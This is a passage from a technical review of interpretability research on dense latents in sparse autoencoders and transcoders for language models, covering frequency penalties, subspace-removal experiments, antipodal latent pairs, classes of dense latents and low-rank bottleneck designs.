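A more direct test would compare SAEs trained with and without the penalty. One could take the subspace spanned by the ordinary SAE's dense latents and check which latents in the penalised SAE reconstruct it. Several moderately frequent latents with nearly parallel decoder vectors would indicate splitting. Many rare latents with different directions and clear meanings would suggest that the penalty had separated a mixture. A large reconstruction error within the subspace would mean that the SAE had stopped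 representing it. Smith and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### Should dense latents be removed at all?

The reader who questioned the penalty said that high-frequency latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, or for a common feature with several dimensions. If so, splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found some evidence for such a subspace, since different random seeds gave the same subspace but different dense latents.

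One of the researchers replied that something pathological like that was quite plausible. He wrote that the team was sharing an idea that others might find useful, and would probably have checked it further if it had been continuing with SAEs. Another responded to the reader's complaint that the penalty was ad hoc. He argued that machine learning has a long history of ad hoc training methods that work surprisingly well, as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

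That doubt is the weak point in the case for the penalty. An improvement in reliable scores would support the penalty, whatever the reasoning behind it. But if fragments can score well without being meaningful, the improvement is only weak evidence that the SAE has come closer to the model's own features.

Smith and colleagues had listed similar doubts themselves. Dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. Or some might be pathological and others legitimate, and a penalty on frequency alone would then be too blunt because it penalises both kinds equally. The team had not tested the new SAEs extensively on practical tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, and had not combined the penalty with other recent changes to SAE training.

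### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe a modified version of the March method. The main sparsity penalty is now

λ (2/L₀*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L₀*)²

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents and L₀* is a target for it. Despite the square, this term does nothing specific about dense latents, because it depends on how many latents fire and not on which ones. A separate, secondary penalty targets latents with high frequencies.

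With an aggressive version of that secondary penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents that fired more than 10 percent of the time, measured over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the release had a frequency penalty that prevented high-frequency latents from forming. So the method works across many layers and model sizes, at least for keeping latents below a frequency threshold.

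McDougall and colleagues' release lists no matching SAEs without the frequency penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty reduced accuracy or what happened to the dense latents' contribution. In SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, more frequent latents were still slightly less interpretable. This could mean fragments of dense latents survive at moderate frequencies, but broader latents are also harder to describe in general.

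Interpretability in those SAEs barely changed with L0, so the rise seen in March did not clearly reappear. The comparison is loose because the later test used a different Gemma model and only had a language model classify which sequences made a latent fire.

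## 2025: do dense latents come from training or from the model?

A frequency penalty changes an SAE's training but not the language model's activations. In the same spring that DeepMind published its penalty, other researchers instead removed a small part of the activations, kept the training method the same, and checked whether dense latents still appeared. They should still appear if they are a by-product of training, and disappear if they depend on what was removed.

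Two workshop papers at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, addressed this question. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes an experiment of this kind. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) focuses on the opposite pairs that dense latents form. Sun and colleagues, including Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, covered both subjects in a longer paper in June 2025 and revised it that November.

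### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues ran the main experiment on residual stream activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. It had five steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on activations from 1 billion tokens of web text, then measure how often each latent fires on 100 million tokens from another collection.
2. Take the latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens and find the subspace they span.
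3. Set the part of every activation that lies in this subspace to zero. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, x becomes x − QQᵀx.
4. Train a new SAE on the altered activations and look at its firing frequencies.
5. For comparison, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the comparison SAE. Sun and colleagues say virtually none remained, and the workshop paper also found that no new ones appeared.

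The old dense latents were guaranteed not to return, because a latent that points along a direction with no variance left can't improve the reconstruction. It is more informative that new dense latents didn't replace them. The retrained SAE could still fire k latents on every token, so training could have filled the freed places with dense latents along other directions. Instead, latents that fire less often filled nearly all of any freed places.

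This is good evidence against explanations in which training produces dense latents regardless of the data. For instance, a TopK SAE has to fill its k places even on tokens with little to represent, so a few latents might have become all-purpose fillers. Or some latents might have gained an early advantage from their random starting weights and kept it. Both factors were still present when Sun and colleagues retrained the SAE.

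The part they removed was probably small. Their figures imply that a published JumpReLU SAE for the same layer has about 105 dense latents. If the TopK SAEs had a similar number, the dense subspace spanned at most about 105 of the activation's 2,304 dimensions, or less than 5 percent.

The choice of layer 25 is a limitation because that layer may not be typical. Sun and colleagues found that the number of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B stays stable through the middle layers and rises in the last two.

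### Longer training and different seeds

Sun and colleagues also counted the dense latents in each SAE during training. The numbers levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps, so dense latents don't seem to be a temporary stage that longer training would remove, or noise that builds up late. But the curves would look the same if SAEs learned dense latents only because they reduce the loss, since they reduce it as much at the end of training as at the beginning.

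The workshop paper compared SAEs trained from different random seeds and found that they learned much the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. This fits the earlier calculation, in which rotating dense latents within their subspace barely changed the loss, so the starting weights could easily determine which axes an SAE learns. A description of one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary mixture of directions in the subspace, which another SAE trained on the same data won't contain as a latent.

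There are exceptions, such as the two position latents that Gao and colleagues found in every GPT-2 SAE they examined.

Rare latents can also depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared fewer latents when the dictionary was larger or k was higher, and more after longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

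Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. About 10 percent of the latents had a close match in almost none of the other SAEs. But together, these unstable latents spanned nearly the same subspace in each SAE.

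This matches the pattern in the workshop paper, but these latents were not dense. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the latents that reappeared in nearly every SAE. They also contributed little to the reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in 32-dimensional synthetic data, where each example was the sum of eight out of 100 known features. Eighty of the features had their own directions in the full space, and the other 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another SAE. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts something similar for SAEs in general: the starting weights should affect single directions inside a recurring subspace more than the subspace itself.

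The synthetic plane resembles a dense subspace more closely than the unstable GPT-2 latents do. Each of its 20 features is present in 8 percent of the examples, but at least one of them is present in more than 80 percent. So a subspace can be in use in most examples, and recur from seed to seed, without containing any feature that is dense by the usual definition. The seed comparison suggests that dense latents share a subspace with no strongly preferred axes, but it doesn't show whether a few dense features or many rarer ones fill that subspace.

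### Opposite pairs

The product of cosines that Sun and colleagues used to find opposite pairs is called the antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder vector e_i and decoder vector d_i, it is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

If both cosines are −0.97, their product is 0.94. For two unrelated latents, both cosines are small and their product is even smaller. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score close to 1, so Sun and colleagues looked at the cosines separately. They found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

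The score rose strongly with firing frequency, and most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for the last layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and in JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, including one for layer 16. Pairing therefore isn't specific to one activation function or one language model.

None of these SAEs allow latents to take negative values, so the count of dense latents overstates the number of dense directions, perhaps by a factor of nearly two.

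These results bear on the 2024 conjecture by Gao and colleagues that opposite latents are "symptoms of optimization failure", where one latent cancels the other's spurious activations. They often found such pairs among the ten densest latents in a GPT-2 SAE, and the first-token latent and the repetition latent always seemed to have an opposite. The less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable.

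The later results make an optimisation failure unlikely as a general explanation. The workshop paper found that most dense latents have an opposite partner that never fires at the same time, so the two can't cancel each other out. An optimisation failure would also have to recur across different SAE types and language models, whereas the loss favours such pairs. However, Gao and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and studied layer 8 of GPT-2, so some of their pairs might work differently.

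The second latent they observed may look patternless because the signal is lopsided. The first-token latent, for example, is far stronger on the first token than anywhere else. All the striking examples would then lie on one side of zero, and the second latent would receive only the ordinary fluctuations on the other side. This would happen even if the pair copied the coordinate perfectly. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

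As calculated earlier, if a pair scores above 0.9, the nonlinear share of its output is below 5 percent. If the encoder and decoder cosines are also equal, the share is below about 2.6 percent.

Both figures assume exactly opposite encoder vectors and no thresholds. With an encoder cosine of −0.9, the component of one encoder vector orthogonal to the other accounts for 19 percent of its squared length, so the pair's output would also depend on a second coordinate. Still, pairs with scores this high mostly copy a coordinate linearly.

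The workshop paper also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. Sun and colleagues saw this too, in a group of frequent latents whose decoder vectors align with the decoder bias b_dec. The similarity may have a mundane cause. A pair splits a coordinate at zero, and b_dec determines where zero falls. If the coordinate has a large average, b_dec needs a large component along the same direction. We would expect this whether or not the coordinate means anything.

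### Variance as a rival explanation

Sun and colleagues conclude that dense latents are not mere training artefacts and that they arise from a dense subspace of the residual stream. The removal experiment supports this well. The workshop paper also hypothesises that the subspace represents "truly dense language model features". The experiment can't establish that, because the comparison matched the number of latents removed but not the variance.

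The difference in variance could be very large; it was about a hundredfold in the earlier worked example. Removing any high-variance subspace removes the reward for copying it, whether or not the language model uses that subspace.

Suppose we save a model's activations and add Gaussian noise to the saved copies, with a variance of 10λ along each of ten perpendicular directions. The language model never receives this noise. An SAE trained on the copies would learn a dense antipodal pair for each direction, as in the worked example, making 20 dense latents. More training would not remove them. SAEs trained from other seeds would find the same ten-dimensional subspace but could divide it along different axes, because the noise varies equally in every direction within it. If we removed the subspace from the copies and retrained the SAE, the 20 latents would disappear, but they would remain if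 we instead removed the directions of 20 rare latents.

These latents would pass every test described so far, yet they would represent nothing that the model computes.

Real activations differ in that the language model produced everything in them. In that sense, dense latents come from both the model and training, since they need a suitable subspace in the activations and a loss that rewards copying it. But a model can write something into the residual stream that has little effect later. After layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, only a normalisation step and the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores remain, so the model uses a direction at that point only if the direction affects its predictions. The removal experiment changed the SAE's training data but not the model's predictions, so it did not test whether the model uses the subspace.

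It's also unclear how closely dense latents follow variance. Stolfo and colleagues' workshop paper reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The longer paper found this only partly true, because few dense latents apart from the pair for the first principal component lay mostly within the top five components. But a direction outside the top five can still be worth copying if it has enough variance that the rest of the dictionary can't represent more efficiently, and many of the 2,304 dimensions might qualify.

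A better comparison would remove directions outside the dense subspace that have the same total variance. If the number of dense latents fell just as much, the original result would be due to the amount of variance removed, not the particular subspace. If the number stayed the same, the dense subspace would have to differ from other high-variance subspaces, though the difference might only be that its variance is spread over more tokens.

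As a second control, a researcher could randomly swap whole sets of dense-subspace coordinates between tokens before retraining. Each coordinate would keep its distribution, and therefore its variance, but would no longer be related to the text or to the rest of the activation. If as many dense latents appeared as before, variance and the shape of the distribution would be enough to produce them, and their presence alone would not be evidence of a feature. The loss calculations suggest that many would appear.

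Neither control would test whether the model uses the subspace. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the subspace while the language model is running and measure how much worse the predictions become, then do the same with a subspace of equal size and variance that has no dense latents. If removing the dense subspace hurt predictions much more, that would be good evidence that the model relies on it. If both removals hurt predictions equally, that would suggest that dense latents only mark high-variance directions. Sun and colleagues did intervene on some individual latents in the running model, but without a variance-matched comparison.

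## 2025: what dense latents represent

The removal experiment tied dense latents to a particular subspace of Gemma 2 2B's activations but did not show what that subspace contains. To find out, Sun and colleagues examined the dense latents in a published set of JumpReLU SAEs, one for each layer of the model's residual stream, each with about 16,000 latents. They found six recurring classes and devised an automated test for each.

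| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful-word | How well a word's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Above 0.75 |
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from a text boundary | Above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Share of the changes under steering that go in the intended direction | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector's length in the ten directions that affect next-token scores least | Above 0.2 |
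| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes most, or suppresses most, that start with the same character | At least 0.9 |
| PCA | Cosine similarity with the first principal component | Above 0.75 |

A few latents passed more than one test, and Sun and colleagues assigned each to the class whose test they trusted more. They chose the cutoffs for illustration and did not expect the tests to be perfect.

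### Word types and position in the text

In the first few layers, many dense latents respond to the type of word they are on. Sun and colleagues recorded when dense latents fired on 10,000 sentences, about 200,000 tokens, from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech label. They then computed how well each label predicted each latent's firings. Their measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. When both the label and the firing are simply yes or no, it reduces to

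AUC = ½ + ½ [P(label | fires) − P(label | does not fire)]

Labels such as "verb" did poorly, so Sun and colleagues merged nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category, "meaningful words", which reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. A latent would score 0.8 if, for instance, meaningful words made up 90 percent of the tokens it fired on and 30 percent of the rest.

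The label fits only roughly. In one pair of latents from layer 2, one fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, while the other fires on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns, which belong with the meaningful words. Sun and colleagues also settled on the category after narrower ones had failed, so they fitted it to the latents rather than confirming a prediction.

Position latents track how far a token is from the start of the context, the paragraph or the sentence. For each dense latent, Sun and colleagues projected the activation at each token in 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens onto the latent's decoder vector. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between this projection and the token's distance from the beginning of the context, the last newline or the last full stop. ρ is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the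 other rises.

A correlation of 0.4 means that one ranking accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in the other, so a position latent can vary mostly for other reasons. But the position latents stood out from the other dense latents in the plots, and the examples that Sun and colleagues inspected behaved as expected. One layer-5 latent responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. Another responds to the beginnings of paragraphs but not to extra newlines added for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than newline characters.

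It makes sense for this information to be dense, because every token has a position and the model often needs it. For example, predicting a full stop requires a rough estimate of how far into the sentence the current token is.

The division into sentence and paragraph latents is less certain. A new paragraph also starts a new sentence, so latents that correlate with one boundary tend to correlate with the other, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are mixtures of the two. Dorrell's theory of optimal dictionaries also suggests that the division between latents may not match the model's own. Under an L1 penalty and with an ideal encoder, the best dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is. If the model had one direction for all sentence openings and another for paragraph openings, the best dictionary could not have a latent for each. It might instead have one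 latent for paragraph openings and another for the remaining sentence openings. The Gemma SAEs use a different penalty, so this result may not carry over exactly.

### Latents whose topic depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active for long stretches of text. If a latent fired independently on 40 percent of tokens, its runs would average 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, tokens. These latents have much longer runs than chance would produce, and position does not explain them.

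Within a single document, the runs often have a clear topic, but the topic changes from one document to the next. In one text, a latent from layer 12 fired on facts about casinos and its antipodal partner on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. A language model gave specific explanations of the first latent when it saw five examples from one document, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", but vague ones when the examples came from different documents, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

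Sun and colleagues suggest that each pair works like a register, a place where the model notes which of the current text's main ideas is active. They call these latents context-binding and tested the idea by steering, which means changing an activation while the model is generating text:

1. Give Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of web text and collect the phrases, five tokens or longer, on which each latent of a pair fires.
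2. Let the model continue the text normally.
3. Generate two more continuations, one steered towards each latent. To steer, remove the activation's component in the subspace that the pair spans, then add the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text.
4. Have a second language model judge whether each continuation is more like one latent's phrases or the other's, or whether this is unclear.

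A "flip" is a case where the verdict on a steered continuation differs from the verdict on the normal one. A flip is correct if the new verdict matches the direction of steering. Sun and colleagues considered pairs with at least 40 flips and counted a pair as context-binding if more than 75 percent of its flips were correct. Two pairs they show in detail, from layers 12 and 13, scored 76.5 and 81.5 percent.

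If steering did nothing, we would expect about half the flips to be correct. A pair with 40 flips would then pass the cutoff less than once in a thousand tries, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. But the score excludes every continuation whose verdict stayed the same, so a high score shows that steering pushes in the right direction when it changes the topic, not how often it changes the topic.

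The judge then compared the continuations with phrases from other documents. For the 11 best pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5 percent to 53–80 percent.

A latent that binds to a different idea in each document would produce such a rise, but so might other latents. A continuation of a text usually resembles that text, so phrases from the same document will usually help the judge. Repeating the comparison with a latent that has a plain, fixed meaning would be a useful check, since that latent's topic should be recognisable in any document.

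Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could also represent something general that is hard to put into words. Suppose one latent in the pair meant "the main subject" and the other "a side matter". In an article on casinos where the side matter is the search for a buyer, steering towards the second latent would make the model write about the buyer, as the register hypothesis predicts. Phrases from other documents would share no topic, so those verdicts would be unclear too.

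A researcher could distinguish between the two hypotheses by writing pairs of documents about the same two topics, where the main topic of one document is the side topic of the other. If the latents are general features for main and side topics, they should swap topics between the two documents. Registers only have to keep the topics apart, and which latent tracks which topic might depend on something else, such as which topic came first.

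### The near-nullspace and the model's confidence

At layer 25, the last layer, the largest class of dense latents contains those that seem meaningless from the text they fire on. Their role is clearer from how the model turns its final activation into a prediction.

At the end, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to produce one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. W_U amplifies some directions of the activation much more than others, and its singular value decomposition ranks 2,304 perpendicular directions by how much W_U amplifies them. The lowest-ranked directions form a near-nullspace, where changing the activation barely alters any logit. Earlier research had found that a substantial part of the residual stream's length nevertheless lies there.

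An SAE has to reconstruct these directions too, so Sun and colleagues expected some dense latents to specialise in them. For every latent in the layer-25 SAE, they measured α, the share of the encoder vector's length that lies in the bottom ten directions. It was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of latents. Of the rest, 75 percent were dense, and these made up 40 percent of the SAE's dense latents. A dense latent was therefore about 400 times as likely as a non-dense latent to have an α above 0.2.

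The cutoff is not strict, though. An α of 0.2 means that 4 percent (0.2²) of the encoder vector's squared length lies in the near-nullspace, compared with about 0.4 percent for a random direction. So a "nullspace" latent may take most of its input from outside the near-nullspace.

Directions that barely affect the logits can still affect the prediction because of normalisation. Before applying W_U, the model divides the activation by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. (It also rescales each entry by a learned constant, which we can ignore here.) Write the activation as x = s + n, where n is the part in the near-nullspace and s is the rest, and let d be the number of dimensions. Then

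logits ≈ √d · W_U s / √(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

The numerator omits n because W_U nearly erases it, but n still adds to the denominator. A larger n therefore shrinks all the logits by the same factor. The most likely token stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

If a vocabulary has three tokens whose logits are 4, 2 and 0 when n is zero, softmax gives them probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. When n is as long as s, the denominator is √2 times larger, so the logits become 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities become 77, 19 and 5 percent. The entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, rises from 0.64 to 0.95 bits. A model could use such a direction to make its predictions less confident without changing how it ranks the tokens.

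Sun and colleagues used about 10,000 tokens of web text to test whether Gemma does this. For one latent at a time, they removed the information along its decoder vector by setting the activation's component in that direction to the decoder bias's component. They then measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. They tested the latents with α above 0.3, using one from each antipodal pair, and 50 randomly chosen latents.

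Some of the nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the direction it shares with its partner, latent 13748, lowered the entropy, as the formula predicts when the removed part is usually large. Sun and colleagues then repeated the removal while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The effect became much smaller, so most of the effect must come through the divisor. The combined activation of the two latents also correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output.

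The removal experiment had changed only the SAE's training data, but this intervention changed the running model and showed that its predictions depend on this direction. It is harder to establish that the model uses the direction *in order to* regulate its confidence. Removing any large component shortens the activation and changes the divisor, while most randomly chosen latents point along directions where the activation varies little, so a fairer comparison would remove other directions with the same variance. The correlation with entropy is better evidence for regulation, but it comes from a single pair.

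Other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them may track attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning.

If the interpretation of the 14325 pair is right, explanations based on text samples would fail to identify what the pair represents. The model's next-token prediction can be uncertain after almost any word, so the tokens that activate these latents most strongly need not share a visible property. The same could be true of other dense latents that seem to have no pattern.

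### First letters and the first principal component

Alphabet latents also appear in the last layer, but they affect the logits directly. Multiplying a latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix gives the amount the latent adds to each token's logit. Sun and colleagues looked at the 100 tokens each latent raises most and the 100 it lowers most. They classed a latent as an alphabet latent if at least 90 tokens in either set started with the same character, ignoring any leading space.

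At layer 25, 114 latents passed, including 21 dense ones, or 20 percent of the layer's dense latents. For one that fires on 16 percent of tokens, 98 of the 100 tokens start with R. These latents concern the first letter of the *next* token, whereas earlier work on SAEs had found latents for the first letter of the current one.

The remaining 93 alphabet latents were not dense. Some respond to longer beginnings, such as "br" or "cu", and fire on only 0.6 percent of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones. So predicting a first letter does not require a dense latent, though a dense latent is about 35 times as likely as a non-dense one to be an alphabet latent.

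The test uses only the latent's weights, not when it fires. One dense latent for the letter U fires on 11 percent of tokens, but only 1 or 2 percent of English words start with U, so most of its firings must come before something else. The latent might fire whenever a word starting with U is possible, or it might mostly make such words less likely, since a latent can pass the test by either promoting or suppressing them. Removing alphabet latents from the running model would show how much they affect its predictions, but Sun and colleagues did not report doing this.

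The last class is a pair of latents that align with the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. In layer 12, changing L0 or dictionary size neither eliminated such latents nor added many more. They are generally not interpretable at a glance, and their meaning is unknown.

### From early to late layers

The classes appear in different parts of the network. Meaningful-word latents are mostly in the early layers, and sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10. Context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer. Latents that track position in the whole context occur throughout the network. Sun and colleagues describe a shift across the layers from the structure of the text, to its content, and then to control of the output.

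Sun and colleagues also counted the latents above four density thresholds (5, 10, 20 and 30 percent) in every layer. In layers 0 to 4, the number just above 5 or 10 percent fluctuates from layer to layer, mainly because of latents related to parts of speech. There is no such fluctuation above 20 percent, so they attribute it to variation between training runs. A latent that fires on 9 percent of tokens in one SAE might fire on 11 percent in another. From layer 5 to layer 23, the counts are stable at every threshold. They rise in the last two layers, partly because of the alphabet latents, which are dense only there.

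What the dense latents represent could change even if their number stays stable, so Sun and colleagues compared the dense subspaces by their median principal angle, using latents that fire on more than 20 percent of tokens. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already used. Angles near 0 degrees mean the subspaces largely coincide, and angles near 90 degrees mean they have almost nothing in common.

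Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ sharply from all earlier layers. With a threshold of 10 percent, the same groups appear, but the subspaces overlap less.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer and found angles near 90 degrees between all layers. This is a weak baseline, because even two random samples of 100 from the same dictionary of 16,000 would share fewer than one latent on average. We would also expect some overlap between neighbouring layers for anything large in the residual stream. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a strong signal persists until a later layer cancels it, whether or not the model still uses it. The sharp change near the end is more informative, because the layers there must be adding strong new signals or removing old ones.

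### Anthropic's dense transcoder features

Anthropic also examined dense latents, in a different model. In 2024, its interpretability team had called dense latents pathological in SAEs with a high L0. In an informal note from April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson wrote that the team had often assumed such activations were uninterpretable noise. They inspected the ten densest latents (Anthropic calls them "features") in a dictionary of 30 million and found plausible interpretations for six.

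The dictionary came from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, who had used it to trace computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is a cross-layer transcoder. As *Circuit Tracing Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* explains, each latent in such a transcoder takes its input from a single layer's residual stream, but it helps to reconstruct what the MLPs write in all the layers that follow. (An MLP is the block of neurons within a transformer layer.)

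Many of the interpretable latents related to tokenisation or grammar. The densest one responded to content words, and others responded to newlines and commas. One fired where a sentence was unlikely to end, and another at possible ends of sentences or clauses. The content-word latent resembled some phrase-level latents in the earlier workshop study of SAEs, but the others had no clear counterparts there.

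Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable dense latents in such a large dictionary, because they expected feature splitting to break them into rarer ones. They suspected that all ten dense latents had some interpretable role, since they had survived. But a dense latent can survive without any special meaning, because replacing it with several rare latents does not lower an L0 penalty. The six interpretations are one team's best attempts, without a test of how well they predict the latents' activity. Still, they come from another language model and a dictionary more than 1,800 times as large as the Gemma ones, so interpretable dense latents are not unique to Sun and colleagues' SAEs.

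The transcoder's dense latents did not form antipodal pairs. Chen and Batson joined each latent's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector and compared the directions of these vectors. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another. The two most complementary latents, one for unlikely sentence endings and one for possible ones, had a similarity of −0.14, whereas an antipodal pair would have a similarity close to −1.

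This conflicts less with the SAE results than it seems, because SAEs and transcoders have to reproduce different things. An SAE has to reproduce a whole activation, and antipodal pairs do this efficiently. A transcoder only has to reproduce what the MLPs add, so it needs no latents for a signal already in the residual stream that the MLPs don't change.

The MLPs' response to a coordinate also need not reverse when the coordinate changes sign. Where a sentence may end, the model might prepare for a full stop and a new sentence. Where it is unlikely to end, the model has to predict which word comes next, which is a different task rather than the opposite one. Two latents could therefore read opposite conditions and write in nearly unrelated directions. If the encoder vectors of the two sentence-ending latents were exactly opposite, a decoder similarity of −0.14 would mean that 43 percent of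 their squared output was nonlinear, by the formula for pairs given earlier. Chen and Batson reported angles only between decoder vectors, so this figure is illustrative.

For the four latents they could not interpret, they considered an explanation based on the workshop finding that different SAEs share a dense subspace but divide it differently. These latents might make sense only as a group, "perhaps collaborating to implement a higher-rank transformation".

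### How much the classes explain

Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Coverage seems to be best at layer 25, where the nullspace and alphabet classes could together include up to 60 percent of them if the classes do not overlap, so coverage must be lower in many other layers. The PCA class has no known meaning, so some labeled latents still lack a real interpretation.

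Some of the unexplained latents may represent internal quantities that can't be seen in the text, as the entropy pair seems to. Sun and colleagues suspect that others are noisy sums of sparse features, and they know of no reliable way to tell these from truly dense latents. Others may be arbitrary axes of a meaningful subspace. In that case, if the test is a correlation above 0.4, for example, one axis may pass because it happens to contain enough of the position signal, while two axes that share the signal more evenly both fail.

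Dorrell's analysis suggests when an SAE could find the right axes even for features that are often present. Features can meet one of his conditions for a stable solution, whatever their directions, if the others can still take their full range of values when any one of them is off. The features need not be rare, but each must sometimes be off. A quantity such as position in the context is never off, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

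The evidence also comes mainly from one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity level for each layer. Dense latents depend on the random seed, so another SAE for layer 25 might not have 21 dense alphabet latents, even if it spanned the same subspace. Sun and colleagues ran the position and part-of-speech tests only on dense latents, so we don't know how often other latents would pass them.

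Frequent latents were much less interpretable in one study of a non-language model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAEs for Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. It found that almost no latent in a high-frequency band was clearly interpretable, and it focused its main survey on rarer ones. It counted a latent as interpretable if, in at least half of trials, a judge could pick out the example that did not belong, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Broad latents tend to do worse on such a test because their examples have little in common. The band was also defined relative to the other latents in those SAEs, so it may not match the 10 percent threshold.

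Sun and colleagues saw their findings as a challenge to DeepMind's frequency penalty, since a penalty that removes dense latents could damage real features. They suggested changing the SAE's design instead, by reserving part of its capacity for dense subspaces. Running the same tests on rarer latents in the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs would show what happened to the six classes, including whether information about first letters or sentence positions is now split among several latents.

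## 2026: giving dense structure a channel of its own

Sun and colleagues had asked for SAEs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a 2026 ICML paper by Deng, Jin and colleagues, does this by training a small linear path alongside an ordinary SAE. They hypothesise that activations contain a dense component with few dimensions, which the language model needs but a sparse dictionary represents badly, and that this component is a major source of dense latents.

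The idea that some structure is too dense for a sparse dictionary goes back to 2024. Gao and colleagues found that as dictionaries grew, the reconstruction error fell towards a floor above zero. They speculated that the remaining error came from parts of the activations with denser structure than ordinary latents can represent, so larger dictionaries might not remove it. Engels and colleagues followed up and concluded that SAEs mostly miss some large linear subspaces.

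### The linear bottleneck

With the linear path added, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b_dec + W_dec f(x) + U V x

The first two terms are the ordinary SAE. In the third term, V reduces the activation from n numbers to r, and U turns those r numbers back into a vector of length n. The r numbers are not penalised, so they can all be nonzero on every token. The sparse latents then only have to reconstruct what is left, x − UVx.

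The rank r has to be small because if r equalled n, training could make UV the identity matrix, which would reconstruct the activations without the latents. Deng and colleagues used r = 24 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the path can carry about 1 percent of the dimensions.

An antipodal pair of latents without thresholds outputs (e · x) d, as does one dimension of the bottleneck. Twenty-four dimensions can therefore replace 24 such pairs, or 48 latents, without adding to L0.

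We can estimate which directions would end up in the bottleneck when the loss is minimised. In the earlier example, an antipodal pair copied a Gaussian direction with a variance of 10λ. Its firings added 0.75λ per token to the loss, and the remaining error added 0.08λ. A bottleneck dimension avoids both, lowering the loss by about 0.8λ. At a variance of 100λ the reduction is only slightly larger, about 0.95λ. If the variance comes from a single feature present on 0.1 percent of tokens, a latent can represent it while adding only 0.001λ to the loss, so using the bottleneck instead makes almost no difference. The bottleneck should therefore end up with directions that are in use on most tokens, and which of them has the most variance should matter little.

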